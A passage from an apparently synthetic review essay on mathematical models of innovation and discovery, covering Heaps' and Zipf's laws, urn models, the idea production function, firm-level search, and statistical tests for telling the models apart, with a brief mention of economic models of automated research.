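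The paper then checks the model against two quantities that were not used to choose μ. The model predicts that 70 per cent of inventors and 53 per cent of authors produce exactly one event, compared with 75 and 55 per cent in the data. Among people with at least two events, it predicts careers of 3.8 years for inventors and 9.9 years for authors, compared with 5.1 and 9.4 in the data.

The apparent support for the model depends on the formula for μ, which again assumes that every event is a novelty. With the observed shares of novelties, the population grows at abP, the wait becomes bP/(abP+μ), and the same observed waits require exit rates of only 0.23 and 0.11. The predicted share of one-time explorers then falls to 42 per cent for inventors and 16 per cent for authors, which no longer matches the data. A single exit rate probably cannot produce both short waits and so many one-time explorers.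 The likelier explanation is that individuals differ widely, as the paper's supplement documents. Many people patent once, while a minority do it for a living.

Bellina and colleagues expect exits to affect individual careers but not the collective curves. That holds as long as growth is steady. When growth slows, recent arrivals make up a smaller share of everyone ever seen, so a smaller share is still active. With an exit rate of 0.23, about 13 per cent of all inventors ever seen are active when the population grows by 3.4 per cent a year, and 8 per cent when it grows by 2 per cent. The parameter a, the number of events per person ever seen, would drop from 0.0545 to about 0.034, which would slow growth further.

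### More explorers than events

The exponential entry rule violates the model's requirement that the number of newcomers, Dw, never exceed t. The paper states this requirement explicitly. It follows from the definition of an explorer as someone who has produced at least one event, because each newcomer produces a first event on arrival.

In the explosive solution, there are 1/(1−0.99) = 100 explorers and log(100) ≈ 4.6 events at τ = 0.99, just before the singularity. At τ = 0.9999 there are 10,000 explorers and about nine events. Thousands of explorers cannot each have written a paper if there are fewer than ten papers in total. In the ordinary urn with ν = ρ = 1, starting from a single colour, the tenth novelty comes after about 43 events, by which time the rule w = e^D requires 22,000 explorers.

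Suppose that the rule holds and that newcomers arrive as fast as it permits, one with every event. Then w can be at most w0 + t, and

dt/dτ ≤ a·(w0 + t), so t ≤ w0·(e^(aτ) − 1).

Whatever the entry rule, the number of explorers can grow no faster than exponentially at the rate a. The singularity disappears because each new explorer uses up an event, and explorers each produce events at a fixed pace.

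The closed formula for patents fails the same test, although its entry rule is linear. If every patent were a novelty and each novelty brought 1.33 newcomers, every patent would have 1.33 new first inventors, but a patent has only one first inventor. The ceiling for patents by 2020 is 2.1 million, well below the formula's 3.5 million. With the observed share of novelties, there are 0.62 newcomers per patent, which is within the limit of one.

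The ceiling no longer applies if one drops the definition and counts people towards w from when they join a field. They might join long before they publish anything, so they could outnumber the events. But under the rule dt/dτ = a·w, new arrivals would then work at full pace at once, and the explosion would need an infinite number of them. Hyperbolic growth in the number of researchers would run out of people long before the singularity.

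The number of authors can grow faster than the number of papers if papers introduce several new authors at once. *The gold-rush effect* does not address this case because it follows only the first author of each paper. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) describes a network in which whole new teams enter and existing teams gain members. If the average team size settles at a fixed value, the number of distinct authors grows in the long run only in proportion to t. If the average size keeps rising and whole new teams keep arriving, the number of authors grows as t·log t, and the ratio of authors to papers grows without limit. If events per year were still proportional to the number of authors, dt/dτ would grow as t·log t and log t would grow exponentially, so t would grow much faster than exponentially but remain finite on every date.

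Such growth assumes that a paper with ten authors takes no more total author time than a paper with one. Suppose instead that each of the w explorers takes part in a events per year, and that each event needs q explorers. There are then a·w/q events per year. Each event can introduce at most q newcomers, so at most a·w newcomers join per year. The population can therefore grow at most exponentially at the rate a, however large the teams become.

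## The case for constrained search and ideas that get harder to find

Possible combinations multiply far faster than the people and money available to test them. Many economists therefore think that research capacity, rather than the number of possibilities, sets the pace of discovery.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. He argued that potential ideas are abundant and that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn them into usable ones.

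The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which people start with 100 ideas and test every new pair in each period. One per cent of the pairs work, and each test costs $1 million. If the United States had spent its entire 2020 income of $21 trillion on research, it could have paid for 21 million tests. The table continues the example for one more period.

| Period | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Share the economy can test |
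|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | all |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | all |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | all |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | all |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 14% |
| 7 | about 227,600 | 26 billion | 0.08% |

From period 6 onwards, people find 210,000 new ideas per period, however many pairs remain untested. That number rises only if the testing budget does. If each idea earns income that pays for a fixed number of further tests, the budget grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, and growth is exponential. This income explains why each element should keep producing events at a constant rate, which the urn with ringing balls left unexplained.

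Weitzman's limit also removes the TAP equation's need for a success rate of around 10^−300 to prevent explosive growth from a thousand elements. If people test only a tiny part of the possible combinations, an ordinary success rate of 1 per cent is compatible with moderate growth.

But limited resources prevent an explosion only if the success rate stays about constant, and nothing guarantees that. According to the essay, Weitzman also considered what happens if it changes. Growth can stop if combinations become harder to make work and ideas matter enough to the economy, and it can become infinite if combinations become easier to make work.

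### A search window inside each firm

Taalbi applied Weitzman's limit to individual firms and derived Heaps' law from it. In his model, a firm has made t innovations. Of these, D introduced a type of product that was new to the firm, and the rest improved types it already made. The firm searches for new combinations only within a window of W product types, where W may be much smaller than D.

If the firm combines m types at a time, the window contains C(W, m) combinations, or roughly W^m/m! when W is large. A fraction ν of them lead to a new product type. The number that lead to improvements is proportional to a second fraction, ρ, and to the firm's average experience per type, t/D. In each year, then,

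dD/dτ = ν·C(W, m),
dt/dτ = (ν + ρt/D)·C(W, m).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the window:

dD/dt = νD / (νD + ρt).

This is the urn's rate equation with slightly different constants, and it gives Heaps' law with β = ν/ρ when ν is below ρ. The window size affects how many innovations a firm makes in a year but not how D grows with t. A measured β therefore contains no information about how tightly resources limit the search.

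The yearly pace depends on what happens to the window.

- **The window covers everything the firm makes (W = D).** Innovations per year grow as t^(1+β(m−1)). The exponent is above 1, so the firm heads for a singularity.
- **The window never changes size.** Innovations per year grow only as t^(1−β), which makes t grow as τ^(1/β). The firm adds the same number of new product types every year.
- **The window grows by a steady percentage.** Innovations per year grow in proportion to t, so growth is exponential.

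Taalbi expects firms to start in the first regime and settle into the third. In his model, a firm keeps a share d of the fields it searched last time, and newly added fields make up a share s of its new window. The window therefore changes by a factor of d/(1−s). A firm that searched ten fields, kept eight and added four has d = 0.8 and s = 1/3, so its window grows by a factor of 1.2.

If these habits settle at constant averages, the number of combinations in the window grows as e^(gτ) for some rate g. Since t/D grows as t^(1−β), the equation for innovations becomes

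dt/dτ ∼ t^(1−β)·e^(gτ), and so t ∼ e^((g/β)τ).

The yearly number of innovations is then (g/β)·t, which is linear in past innovations. The firm's range of products D grows as W^m, so if the firm combines pairs (m = 2), its window W needs to grow only as the square root of D.

Constrained search with a window of fixed size produces only power-law growth. The model gets exponential growth by assuming that firms can keep widening their search by the same percentage forever.

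### Swedish innovations from 1908 to 2016

Taalbi tested the model on 3,086 innovations by 1,493 Swedish organisations, drawn from articles in two engineering trade journals. He left out advertisements and notices based on press releases. The data include 54 of the 71 innovations on one published list of major Swedish engineering innovations and 40 of the 49 on another.

| Relation | Prediction | Estimate |
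|---|---|---|
| Exponent linking yearly innovations to past innovations | 1 in the long run | 0.997 |
| The same exponent at an early stage | above 1 | about 1.5 |
| Heaps exponent for product types within a firm | below 1 | 0.587 |
| Exponent for the number of firms with a given innovation total | about 2 | 2.55 in 1970, 2.01 in 1990, 2.07 in 2010 |

The estimate of 0.997 means that a firm with 10 per cent more past innovations makes about 10 per cent more new ones in a year. The standard error is 0.022, and controlling for search habits and firm age hardly changes the estimate. The early value of 1.5 is close to the 1.59 that the first regime gives for pairs when β is 0.587, but that formula assumes a firm has many product types, and firms in the early phase have few.

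The evidence for linearity is weaker than the small standard error suggests. The organisations made an average of two innovations each, and even the most prolific made only about 160. When Taalbi averaged across firms with the same number of past innovations, which gives the rare prolific firms more weight, the exponent fell to 0.645. It rose to between 0.86 and 1.02 once he controlled for search habits. Few firms in the data made enough innovations to show the long-run regime, which is the one that matters for acceleration.

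The distribution of innovations across firms is also a weak test of the model. The model gives a power law with an exponent of 2 if all firms grow at similar rates, and a log-normal distribution if their rates vary at random. The log-normal fitted significantly better in 1970, and neither was clearly better in 1990 or 2010. The data are evidence against strongly superlinear growth within firms, since no single firm came to dominate.

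Taalbi also found that past products constrain the direction of search. Firms were more likely to enter fields that other firms had combined with their existing ones. When the oil crisis of the 1970s hit Swedish industry, shipbuilders and paper makers had far fewer routes into new fields than steel and radio producers.

Taalbi points out that exponential growth within firms would still allow faster growth in the whole economy if the number of firms or inventors rose quickly enough.

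### The idea production function

Economists describe this growth for a whole economy with the idea production function, in the form that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made standard:

dA/dτ = δ·w^λ·A^φ.

- **A** is the stock of ideas, usually inferred from productivity.
- **w** is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant.
- **λ** is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate one another's work.
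- **φ** is the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones. It is positive if they make new ideas easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of ideas, δ·w^λ/A^(1−φ). That rate can stay constant only if the numerator and the denominator grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n and φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate is therefore

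g_A = λn/(1−φ).

If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, ideas grow by 3 per cent a year when φ is 0 and by 1.5 per cent when φ is −1. If the number of researchers stops growing, ideas keep accumulating but their percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Earlier models, such as Paul Romer's 1990 model, in effect set φ to 1. A constant number of researchers then produces exponential growth forever, and a larger number produces faster growth. Jones rejected this because it does not match the record of the industrialised countries. Population still matters in his version, because any number of people can use an idea at once. He explained in a later review (Jones 1998, in *Growth*) that in such models a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

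If φ is above 1, even a constant number of researchers produces a finite-time singularity.

### Heaps' law as a special case

Heaps' law turns into the same equation if explorers are researchers and each produces events at a steady rate a. Then dt/dτ = a·w, and D = c·t^β for some constant c. By the chain rule,

dD/dτ = βc·t^(β−1)·a·w.

Since t is (D/c)^(1/β), the factor t^(β−1) is proportional to D^(1−1/β). So

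dD/dτ ∼ w·D^(1−1/β).

This is the idea production function with D in place of A, λ = 1 and φ = 1 − 1/β. Because 1 − φ equals 1/β, the long-run growth rate of D is βn, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers.

| β | φ | Growth of D if researchers increase by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Gutenberg words) | −1.22 | 1.8% |
| 0.587 (Swedish product types) | −0.70 | 2.3% |
| 0.77 (Wikipedia pages) | −0.30 | 3.1% |
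| 1 | 0 | 4% |

The Swedish figure describes the product range of single firms, and the exponent for the whole economy could be different.

Under this mapping, the economists' model and the model with a growing number of explorers differ mainly in what determines w. In Jones's model, the growth rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. Under the linear entry rule, w depends on D instead, and growth is slower than exponential whenever β is below 1.

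Heaps' law also covers only part of the range of φ that economists consider, which often includes values between 0 and 1. Because β is at most 1, φ is at most 0, so no Heaps exponent can represent a world in which past discoveries make the next one easier to find.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces. It reports that research productivity fell in every industry, product and group of firms examined. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

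The 18-fold fall in research productivity gives a rough value of φ. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 22 times in 45 years, while research productivity halved a little over four times. With λ = 1, 1 − φ is the number of halvings divided by the number of doublings, or about 0.19, so φ is about 0.8.

This φ is positive even though chips are a famous case of ideas getting harder to find. Both can be true because research productivity measures percentage growth. On these figures, each researcher now adds roughly 200,000 times as many transistors per chip as in the early 1970s, but the percentage gain per researcher is one eighteenth of what it was. The corresponding Heaps exponent would be 1/0.19, or about 5, which is impossible because an event can contain at most one novelty.

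Falling research productivity also does not imply that novelties are becoming rarer. Under Heaps' law, the percentage growth of D per researcher is βa/t, which falls as events accumulate, even when β is 1. If every paper contained a new idea and every scientist wrote one paper a year, research productivity would still halve each time the total number of papers doubled. Bloom and colleagues' finding requires only that φ be below 1, whereas a decline in novelties per event requires φ below 0.

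A more basic difference is that D counts every distinct item equally. The transistor adds 1 to D, and so does a combination of patent codes that nobody uses again. How D translates into productivity depends on how much each novelty raises it. A constant number of novelties per year would be enough for exponential growth if each raised productivity by the same percentage, but the yearly number would have to grow exponentially if each raised it by the same absolute amount.

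Research productivity can also fall because researchers change where they look. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023 and finds that inventions became less and less alike. In the nineteenth century, inventors often independently invented the same thing. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both submitted telephone designs to the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Such cases have since fallen by more than 98 per cent relative to the number of patents.

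In the model of Ganguli and colleagues, inventors who are further apart face less competition and invest more in each idea, but learn less from one another. They attribute about 40 per cent of the long-run fall in US research productivity to this effect. That share depends on their model. The finding that patents have become less similar also depends on how the texts are compared, since an older method based on word frequencies shows them becoming more alike. The fall in collisions is independent evidence for their view. Less duplication should also make a larger share of patents novel, so the slowdown in novelties per event could ease while research productivity fell.

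### Population and technology feeding each other

The number of researchers could depend on past ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that it did for most of history, because better technology allowed more people to survive and more people had more ideas. In his simplest model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, which corresponds to φ = 1.

The argument does not need so high a value of φ. Suppose that output is A·N^(2/3), where N is population and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A/N^(1/3). If population grows whenever income rises above subsistence, income stays near that level and N grows as A³. If the number of people searching for ideas is proportional to N, and λ is 1, then

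dA/dτ ∼ A^(3+φ).

Growth is hyperbolic whenever φ is above −2. If A is the number of distinct ideas, this requires β above one third. With β = 0.587, the exponent is about 2.3. Heaps' law is therefore compatible with hyperbolic growth even though ideas are getting harder to find, if each discovery supports enough additional discoverers. The linear entry rule did not produce hyperbolic growth because the number of explorers rose only in proportion to D rather than to its cube.

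Kremer found that the growth rate of world population rose roughly in line with the size of the population for most of the time from one million BC until the mid-twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the connected land mass of Europe, Asia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their size. This evidence is suggestive, but four regions are a very small sample.

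New data show that population is at best a rough guide to the number of ideas. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to record the dates and places of innovations described in Wikipedia articles. Through much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of these innovations, which were far more concentrated than people. Wikipedia probably covers some societies better than others, but Kremer's simple version can hold between countries only if they differ little in the number of ideas per person.

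The feedback broke down when rising incomes stopped leading to larger families. Because population no longer follows technology, the equation returns to Jones's case, in which growth depends on the population growth rate n. Slowing population growth therefore threatens progress, as Clancy also notes in *What if we could automate invention?*.

### Drawing the best recipe from a thin tail

In Weitzman's theory, combinations have no effect on the long-run growth rate. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, called this disappointing and proposed a model in which they affect it. The model has N ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each one, so there are K = 2^N recipes, most of them useless. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far.

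After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Suppose that the chance of a productivity above z is e^(−z), which is a thin tail because very good recipes are extremely rare. The best of K draws then has a productivity of about log K. With K = 2^N,

best productivity ≈ log(2^N) = 0.69·N.

Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 7. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 14. The number of recipes increases a thousandfold, but productivity only doubles. Jones assumes that the number of ingredients, N, follows the idea production function, so it grows exponentially as long as the number of researchers does, and productivity grows with it.

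The rapid growth in the number of possibilities and the growing difficulty of improving on the best one therefore cancel out, but only for certain tails. With a normal distribution, productivity grows at half the rate of N. With a log-normal distribution, the tail is thick enough for growth to accelerate without limit. With the thinner-tailed Gompertz distribution, productivity grows only linearly.

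The 1/K chance of a record is also almost exactly the chance of a novelty in Hoppe's urn with θ = 1. If each tested recipe is an event and each record a novelty, a million events bring only about 14 novelties, a much stronger slowdown per event than under Heaps' law. Records per year still grow exponentially, because the total number of records rises in proportion to log K, and so to N.

Jones contrasts this with a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, in which the number of draws grows only exponentially and the tail is thick. Kortum's model also produces exponential productivity growth, but the yearly number of valuable ideas stays constant because each is a large improvement. Jones cites the rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers as evidence for his own version. The breakthrough patents matter most, because the other two numbers could rise through ideas of little value.

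The weak point of the recipe model is the resources that search would require. Adding a 300th ingredient creates about 10^90 new recipes, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth would slow if evaluating each recipe used resources, because resources grow at most exponentially. With the thin tail above, productivity would rise by only a constant amount each year. The model works if researchers can discard nearly all combinations without examining them. The essay compares this to the experience of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never reached his conscious mind.

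Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put combinations directly into the idea production function. In their model, as the possibilities multiply, researchers become less able to search them, so combinations speed up discovery at first but lose their effect later. Jones notes that this assumption prevents explosive growth.

Neither of these models requires old ideas to become obsolete, unlike the model in which obsolescence limits the explosion. Jones cites a 2013 study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that more than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new US patents. This favours a shortage of research capacity over a shortage of usable ingredients as the constraint.

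### Researchers that people can build

The number of researchers need not follow population if machines can do research. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Davidson and colleagues and the research group Epoch both used the idea production function in 2025 to model an "intelligence explosion". If machines did all the work in production and research, and people reinvested a fixed share of output in building more of them, the number of machines would grow at a percentage rate proportional to A. The growing number of machine researchers would in turn keep raising A. With λ = 1 and φ = −0.70, the yearly increase in machines would be proportional to their number to the power 1.37, which makes growth hyperbolic. The essay adds that automating only part of the work is enough if that part is large enough. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that AI can keep up in the long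 run, because every field eventually accumulates too many ideas for any machine to search all their combinations. But the feedback in this model does not require searching them all, and it continues even when φ is strongly negative. Weitzman's limit would still apply if tests also needed something that machines could not multiply, such as the years it takes to find out whether a drug prolongs life.

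## Can Heaps' and Zipf's laws tell the models apart?

Taalbi's model of firms with a limited search window has almost the same rate equation as the urn with triggering, so a record with the right β and α fits both. Many other processes give the same exponents. Researchers therefore use sharper tests, which compare how much D varies between sequences, how long the gaps between novelties are, and which elements occur together.

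### Other routes to the same exponents

A Zipf ranking is almost enough by itself, since Lü and colleagues derived Heaps' law from a stable ranking without any random draws. Rosillo-Rodes, Hébert-Dufresne and Dodds (2025), in *Complete asymptotic type-token relationship for growing complex systems*, make that result more exact. In their artificial system, the count of the element at rank R is always proportional to R^(−α), and the newest element has a count of 1. Adding up the counts gives

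t ≈ D/(1−α) + ζ(α)·D^α,

where ζ(α), the Riemann zeta function, is a constant for any given α other than 1. For α above 1 the second term outgrows the first, and β = 1/α. They conclude that Heaps' law is a consequence of Zipf's law and not a separate phenomenon. Neither derivation explains where the ranking comes from.

Other processes also produce Zipf's law. In the Yule–Simon model, which goes back to Udny Yule (1925) and Herbert Simon (1955), the next event is a novelty with a fixed probability p. Otherwise it copies an earlier event picked at random. D therefore grows as pt, so β is always 1, and α is 1 − p. Damián Zanette and Marcelo Montemurro adapted the model in 2005 by letting p fall as t^(β−1). Copying still produces Zipf's law in their version, but Heaps' law is assumed through the choice of p.

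The Poisson–Dirichlet process, a common statistical model of text, is the variant of the urn in which every draw adds the same number of balls. The probability that a draw is a novelty is (N0 + νD)/(N0 + ρt). The process requires ν to be less than ρ, so it cannot produce linear growth.

Mazzolini, Grilli and colleagues (2018), in *Zipf and Heaps laws from dependency structures in component systems*, start from the fact that installing a program also installs everything it needs. Their model picks components at random and adds everything each one requires, directly or indirectly, so components that many others need appear often. If each component needs k others on average, α is k. D grows at first in proportion to t, then as t^(1/k), and levels off once every component has appeared. With 1,000 components and k = 1.5, about ten form a core that nearly everything else needs.

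Another mechanism can be pictured as a ball bouncing down a staircase. The ball starts on a random step and bounces to any lower step with equal probability until it reaches the bottom, and then the process starts again. It visits step i with a frequency proportional to 1/i, which is Zipf's law with α = 1. If each ball splits into m balls at every bounce, α is m. The steps can stand for words, since each word in a sentence narrows the choice of the next. *Heaps' law, statistics of shared components, and temporal patterns* (Mazzolini, Colliva and colleagues, 2018) shows that the number of different steps visited also grows sublinearly before it levels off.

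The most awkward case for triggering comes from Holehouse, Redner and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model of function growth explains hidden self-similarities*. They model how cells, cities and US federal agencies add new functions, such as proteins or occupations. In the simplest version, the chance of a novelty is inversely proportional to D, which gives

dD/dt = p₀/D, and so D = √(2p₀t).

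This is Heaps' law with β = ½. If existing functions also grow in proportion to their size, α is 2. The urn with ρ = 2 and ν = 1 has the same exponents, but in the model of functions every novelty makes the next one less likely, which is the opposite of triggering.

### How much D varies between sequences

Taylor's law is named after Lionel Taylor, who in 1961 compared the variation in animal populations with their average density. To apply it to novelties, one counts the number of distinct elements, D, in the first t events of each of many sequences, then compares the standard deviation of D across the sequences with its mean. If the standard deviation grows as a power of the mean, the exponent is called the Taylor exponent.

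If novelties arrive independently, the standard deviation of their number grows as the square root of the mean, an exponent of ½. In the Yule–Simon model, for example, the number of novelties after t events has mean pt and variance p(1−p)t. Draws from a fixed Zipf list behave similarly. With α = 2, a million draws give about 1,380 distinct elements with a standard deviation of 24, less than 2 per cent of the mean. After 100 million draws, the standard deviation is about half a per cent of the mean.

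With triggering, a run that gets ahead early by chance keeps its relative lead. When ν is below ρ, the urn's rate equation is approximately dD/dt = (ν/ρ)·D/t in a long run. A run with 10 per cent more colours than average therefore gains new ones 10 per cent faster and stays 10 per cent ahead. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, which gives an exponent of 1. In the model of Holehouse and colleagues, by contrast, a run that gets ahead slows down, and its relative lead shrinks.

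In 2018, Tria and colleagues compared several processes by simulating each one 100 times for a million steps. The last row of the table comes from a separate study of texts.

| Process | β | α | Taylor exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from one fixed Zipf list | 1/α | above 1 | ½ |
| Yule–Simon | 1 | 1 − p | ½ |
| Zanette–Montemurro | chosen in advance | 1/β | ½ |
| Poisson–Dirichlet | ν/ρ | ρ/ν | 1 |
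| Urn with triggering, ν below ρ | ν/ρ | ρ/ν | 1 |
| Draws from word lists that vary with the topic | as in the texts | as in the texts | 1 |

When ν is greater than ρ, the urn's exponent lies between ½ and 1. Tria and colleagues calculated in 2020 that it is ρ/ν when ν is less than 2ρ, and ½ when ν is larger.

Real texts have an exponent close to 1. In *Scaling laws and fluctuations in the statistics of word frequencies*, Gerlach and Altmann (2014) found that the standard deviation of vocabulary size was about a tenth of the mean, regardless of text length, in the English Wikipedia, the articles of the journal PLOS ONE, and Google's collection of books from 1520 to 2008. This rules out the Yule–Simon and Zanette–Montemurro models, as well as the assumption that all texts have the same word frequencies.

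Linguists also use the name Taylor's law for a measure of how much a single word's count varies between stretches of text. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) reports an exponent of 0.62 for one text on this measure, which does not describe vocabulary growth.

### Triggering, or simply different texts?

Gerlach and Altmann explain the exponent of 1 without triggering. A text's topic changes the frequencies of many words at once. "Network" makes up about 0.03 per cent of the words in PLOS ONE, but its frequency varies more than tenfold between articles, and related words rise and fall with it. Because these frequencies vary together, the variation does not average out in longer texts. When Gerlach and Altmann gave each article its own word frequencies and drew words independently, they matched both the average vocabulary and the exponent of 1. Shuffling the words within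 each article left the exponent unchanged, so the extra variation comes from differences between texts, not from word order.

The Poisson–Dirichlet process shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each drawn ball goes back with one copy. The probability of drawing red, red, blue is ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and the probability of red, blue, red is ½ × ⅓ × ½, which is also 1/12. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many reds and blues it contains, a property called exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable sequence of two colours is equivalent to independent draws from fixed frequencies chosen at random beforehand. This urn is equivalent to picking a number between 0 and 1 at random and then repeatedly tossing a coin with that chance of landing red. John Kingman extended the theorem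 to an unlimited number of colours.

The Poisson–Dirichlet process is also exchangeable. An urn that gains new contents with every novelty therefore gives the same probabilities as independent draws from an infinite list that was complete before the first draw, provided that each sequence has its own list. No test of the events alone can distinguish the two. Tria and colleagues count the process as an example of the adjacent possible because its chance of a novelty depends on how many there have been. This describes the formula fairly, but the equivalence weakens their conjecture that an expanding space of possibilities is necessary.

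The original urn with triggering is not exchangeable, because a novelty adds more balls than a repeat does. Santoro and colleagues found that shuffling the sequences it generates changes their growth curve. The extra balls cause this change, rather than triggering itself, since the exchangeable version also includes triggering.

The size of the variation is a stricter test than the exponent. For the Poisson–Dirichlet version with a large starting stock, the variance formula that Tria and colleagues gave in 2020 implies a standard deviation of about

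√(β(1−β)·ρ/N0)

as a share of the mean. Santoro and colleagues fitted this version to the growth curves of three long books, by John Greenleaf Whittier, William Dean Howells and Gilbert Parker. Their parameters imply a spread of 2 to 3 per cent, whereas texts of equal length differ by about 10 per cent. So the urn has the right exponent for texts, but chance within it accounts for only a small part of the real variation. The rest probably comes from differences between authors and subjects.

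Tria and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the Taylor exponent. Their 2020 analysis covered 100 books, cut to 200,000 words each, and hundreds of equal-length stretches of Last.fm plays, Twitter hashtags and del.icio.us tags. The exponent was about 1 for hashtags and tags but clearly above 1 for books and Last.fm plays, and the plain urn cannot produce an exponent above 1. In simulations, the exponent rose above 1 over a long range when each sequence had its own randomly chosen ν, ρ or N0, and also when the urn included semantic triggering. Giving every book its own parameters resembles Gerlach and Altmann's idea that every text has its own frequencies.

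Shuffling within each sequence hardly changed the results for hashtags and tags, but it did change those for books and songs. Word order therefore plays some role, though Tria and colleagues leave the mechanism unexplained.

### Runs of repeats

Santoro and colleagues studied unbroken runs of novelties and of repeats, which they call avalanches. Runs of novelties are short, while runs of repeats range from a single event to many thousands. If the chance P of a novelty stays constant for a while, the probability that exactly l repeats separate two successive novelties is P(1−P)^l. At the end of the Gutenberg collection, about one word in 1,100 was new, so the average gap would be about 1,100 words, and only one gap in a hundred would exceed 5,000. Averaging this formula over the whole sequence, as P falls, gives the predicted distribution of gaps.

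A single urn matched the gaps on GitHub and Twitter, but reproducing the long gaps in Gutenberg and Wikipedia required joining artificial texts from many urns end to end. Before joining them, Santoro and colleagues replaced the elements of each artificial text with the words of the corresponding real text, matched by frequency rank. This gives the artificial texts the real overlap between vocabularies, so some of the agreement comes from the data.

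A single urn fits individual Wikipedia pages well, but not individual books. For Whittier's poems, the growth curve requires a ν/ρ of 0.52, while the gaps require 0.32. Santoro and colleagues suggest that a book, like the whole of Wikipedia, mixes several topics.

The close match on GitHub and Twitter is not evidence for triggering in particular. The formula for the gaps depends only on the chance of a novelty at each point in the sequence, which the growth curve already fixes. Any process in which each event is independently a novelty, with the same falling chance, has the same gaps. The Zanette–Montemurro model is one such process, and its novelties trigger nothing. Santoro and colleagues found that the original urn, the Poisson–Dirichlet version and the semantic urn have identical gaps when their growth curves agree. The test can detect whether a record behaves like one process or like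 several joined together.

The test also includes a scaling rule, under which the longest gaps grow as t^(1−β). For β = ½, the longest gaps about double when the sequence becomes four times as long. All seven data sets followed this rule, including the two that a single urn fails to reproduce, so the rule does not tell the models apart either.

### Which elements occur together

Tests that track the elements themselves have more power. Mazzolini and colleagues found that the dependency model's growth curve is practically the same as that of independent draws with the same frequencies. The two differ in the mutual information between pairs of components, which measures how much knowing that one component is present helps predict whether another is. Independent draws give values near zero, apart from chance fluctuations, while the dependency model also gives some strongly linked pairs, as a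 program and the library it needs would be.

The models also differ in where common elements appear. In the Yule–Simon model and the simple urn, the earliest elements become the most common, so common elements are concentrated near the beginning. Real texts do not show this bias. The staircase model is closer to real texts in this respect, but it does not reproduce burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur several times close together and then disappear for a long stretch.

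*The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) extends Heaps' law to sequences of two or more consecutive elements. In "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw me", six of the ten words are novelties, as are eight of the nine adjacent pairs, since only "the dog" repeats. Each length of sequence has its own Heaps exponent, and real sequences with the same exponent for single items can have different exponents for longer ones. The paper reproduces these differences with a walk on a network that gains new links as the walker explores. Independent draws from a fixed list cannot vary the exponents separately, because the frequencies of single items determine those of pairs.

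This is the most promising way to test theories of combination, in which a novelty is often a new pairing of old things. But it still tests how people move between elements. A pair of songs may be new because one opened the way to the other, or because a playlist put them next to each other.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Many reports of Zipf's law rely on fitting a straight line to a plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, warns that such fits can give badly wrong exponents and do not show whether the data follow a power law.

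A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, is a common alternative to a power law. If the number of elements used x times follows a log-normal curve centred on x = 1, with a standard deviation of 3 in the natural logarithm of x, its slope on logarithmic axes steepens from about −1.3 at 10 uses to −1.8 at 1,000. A straight line with a slope of −1.5 still accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variation in that range. The two curves differ greatly at higher counts, where the log-normal keeps getting steeper, but there are few data there.

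Clauset and his co-authors recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the value that makes the observed data most probable.
2. Simulate data from the fitted power law and check how often they deviate from it as much as the real data do. If this almost never happens, reject the power law.
3. Compute how probable the same data are under a rival distribution, such as a log-normal, and compare.

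In some of their data sets the power law survived, and in others they ruled it out.

*Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) shows a weakness in this procedure. The test assumes that observations are independent as well as that they follow a power law, so it may reject a true power law only because the observations are dependent. Gerlach and Altmann built an artificial sequence that follows a power law exactly in the long run but in which each value depends on the previous one. The standard test almost always rejected it. In a sequence of 100,000 values, observations became independent only about 407 steps apart, so the sequence was equivalent to about 245 independent observations. When they shuffled the sequence and kept only that many values, the test wrongly rejected the power law 5 per cent of the time, the intended rate.

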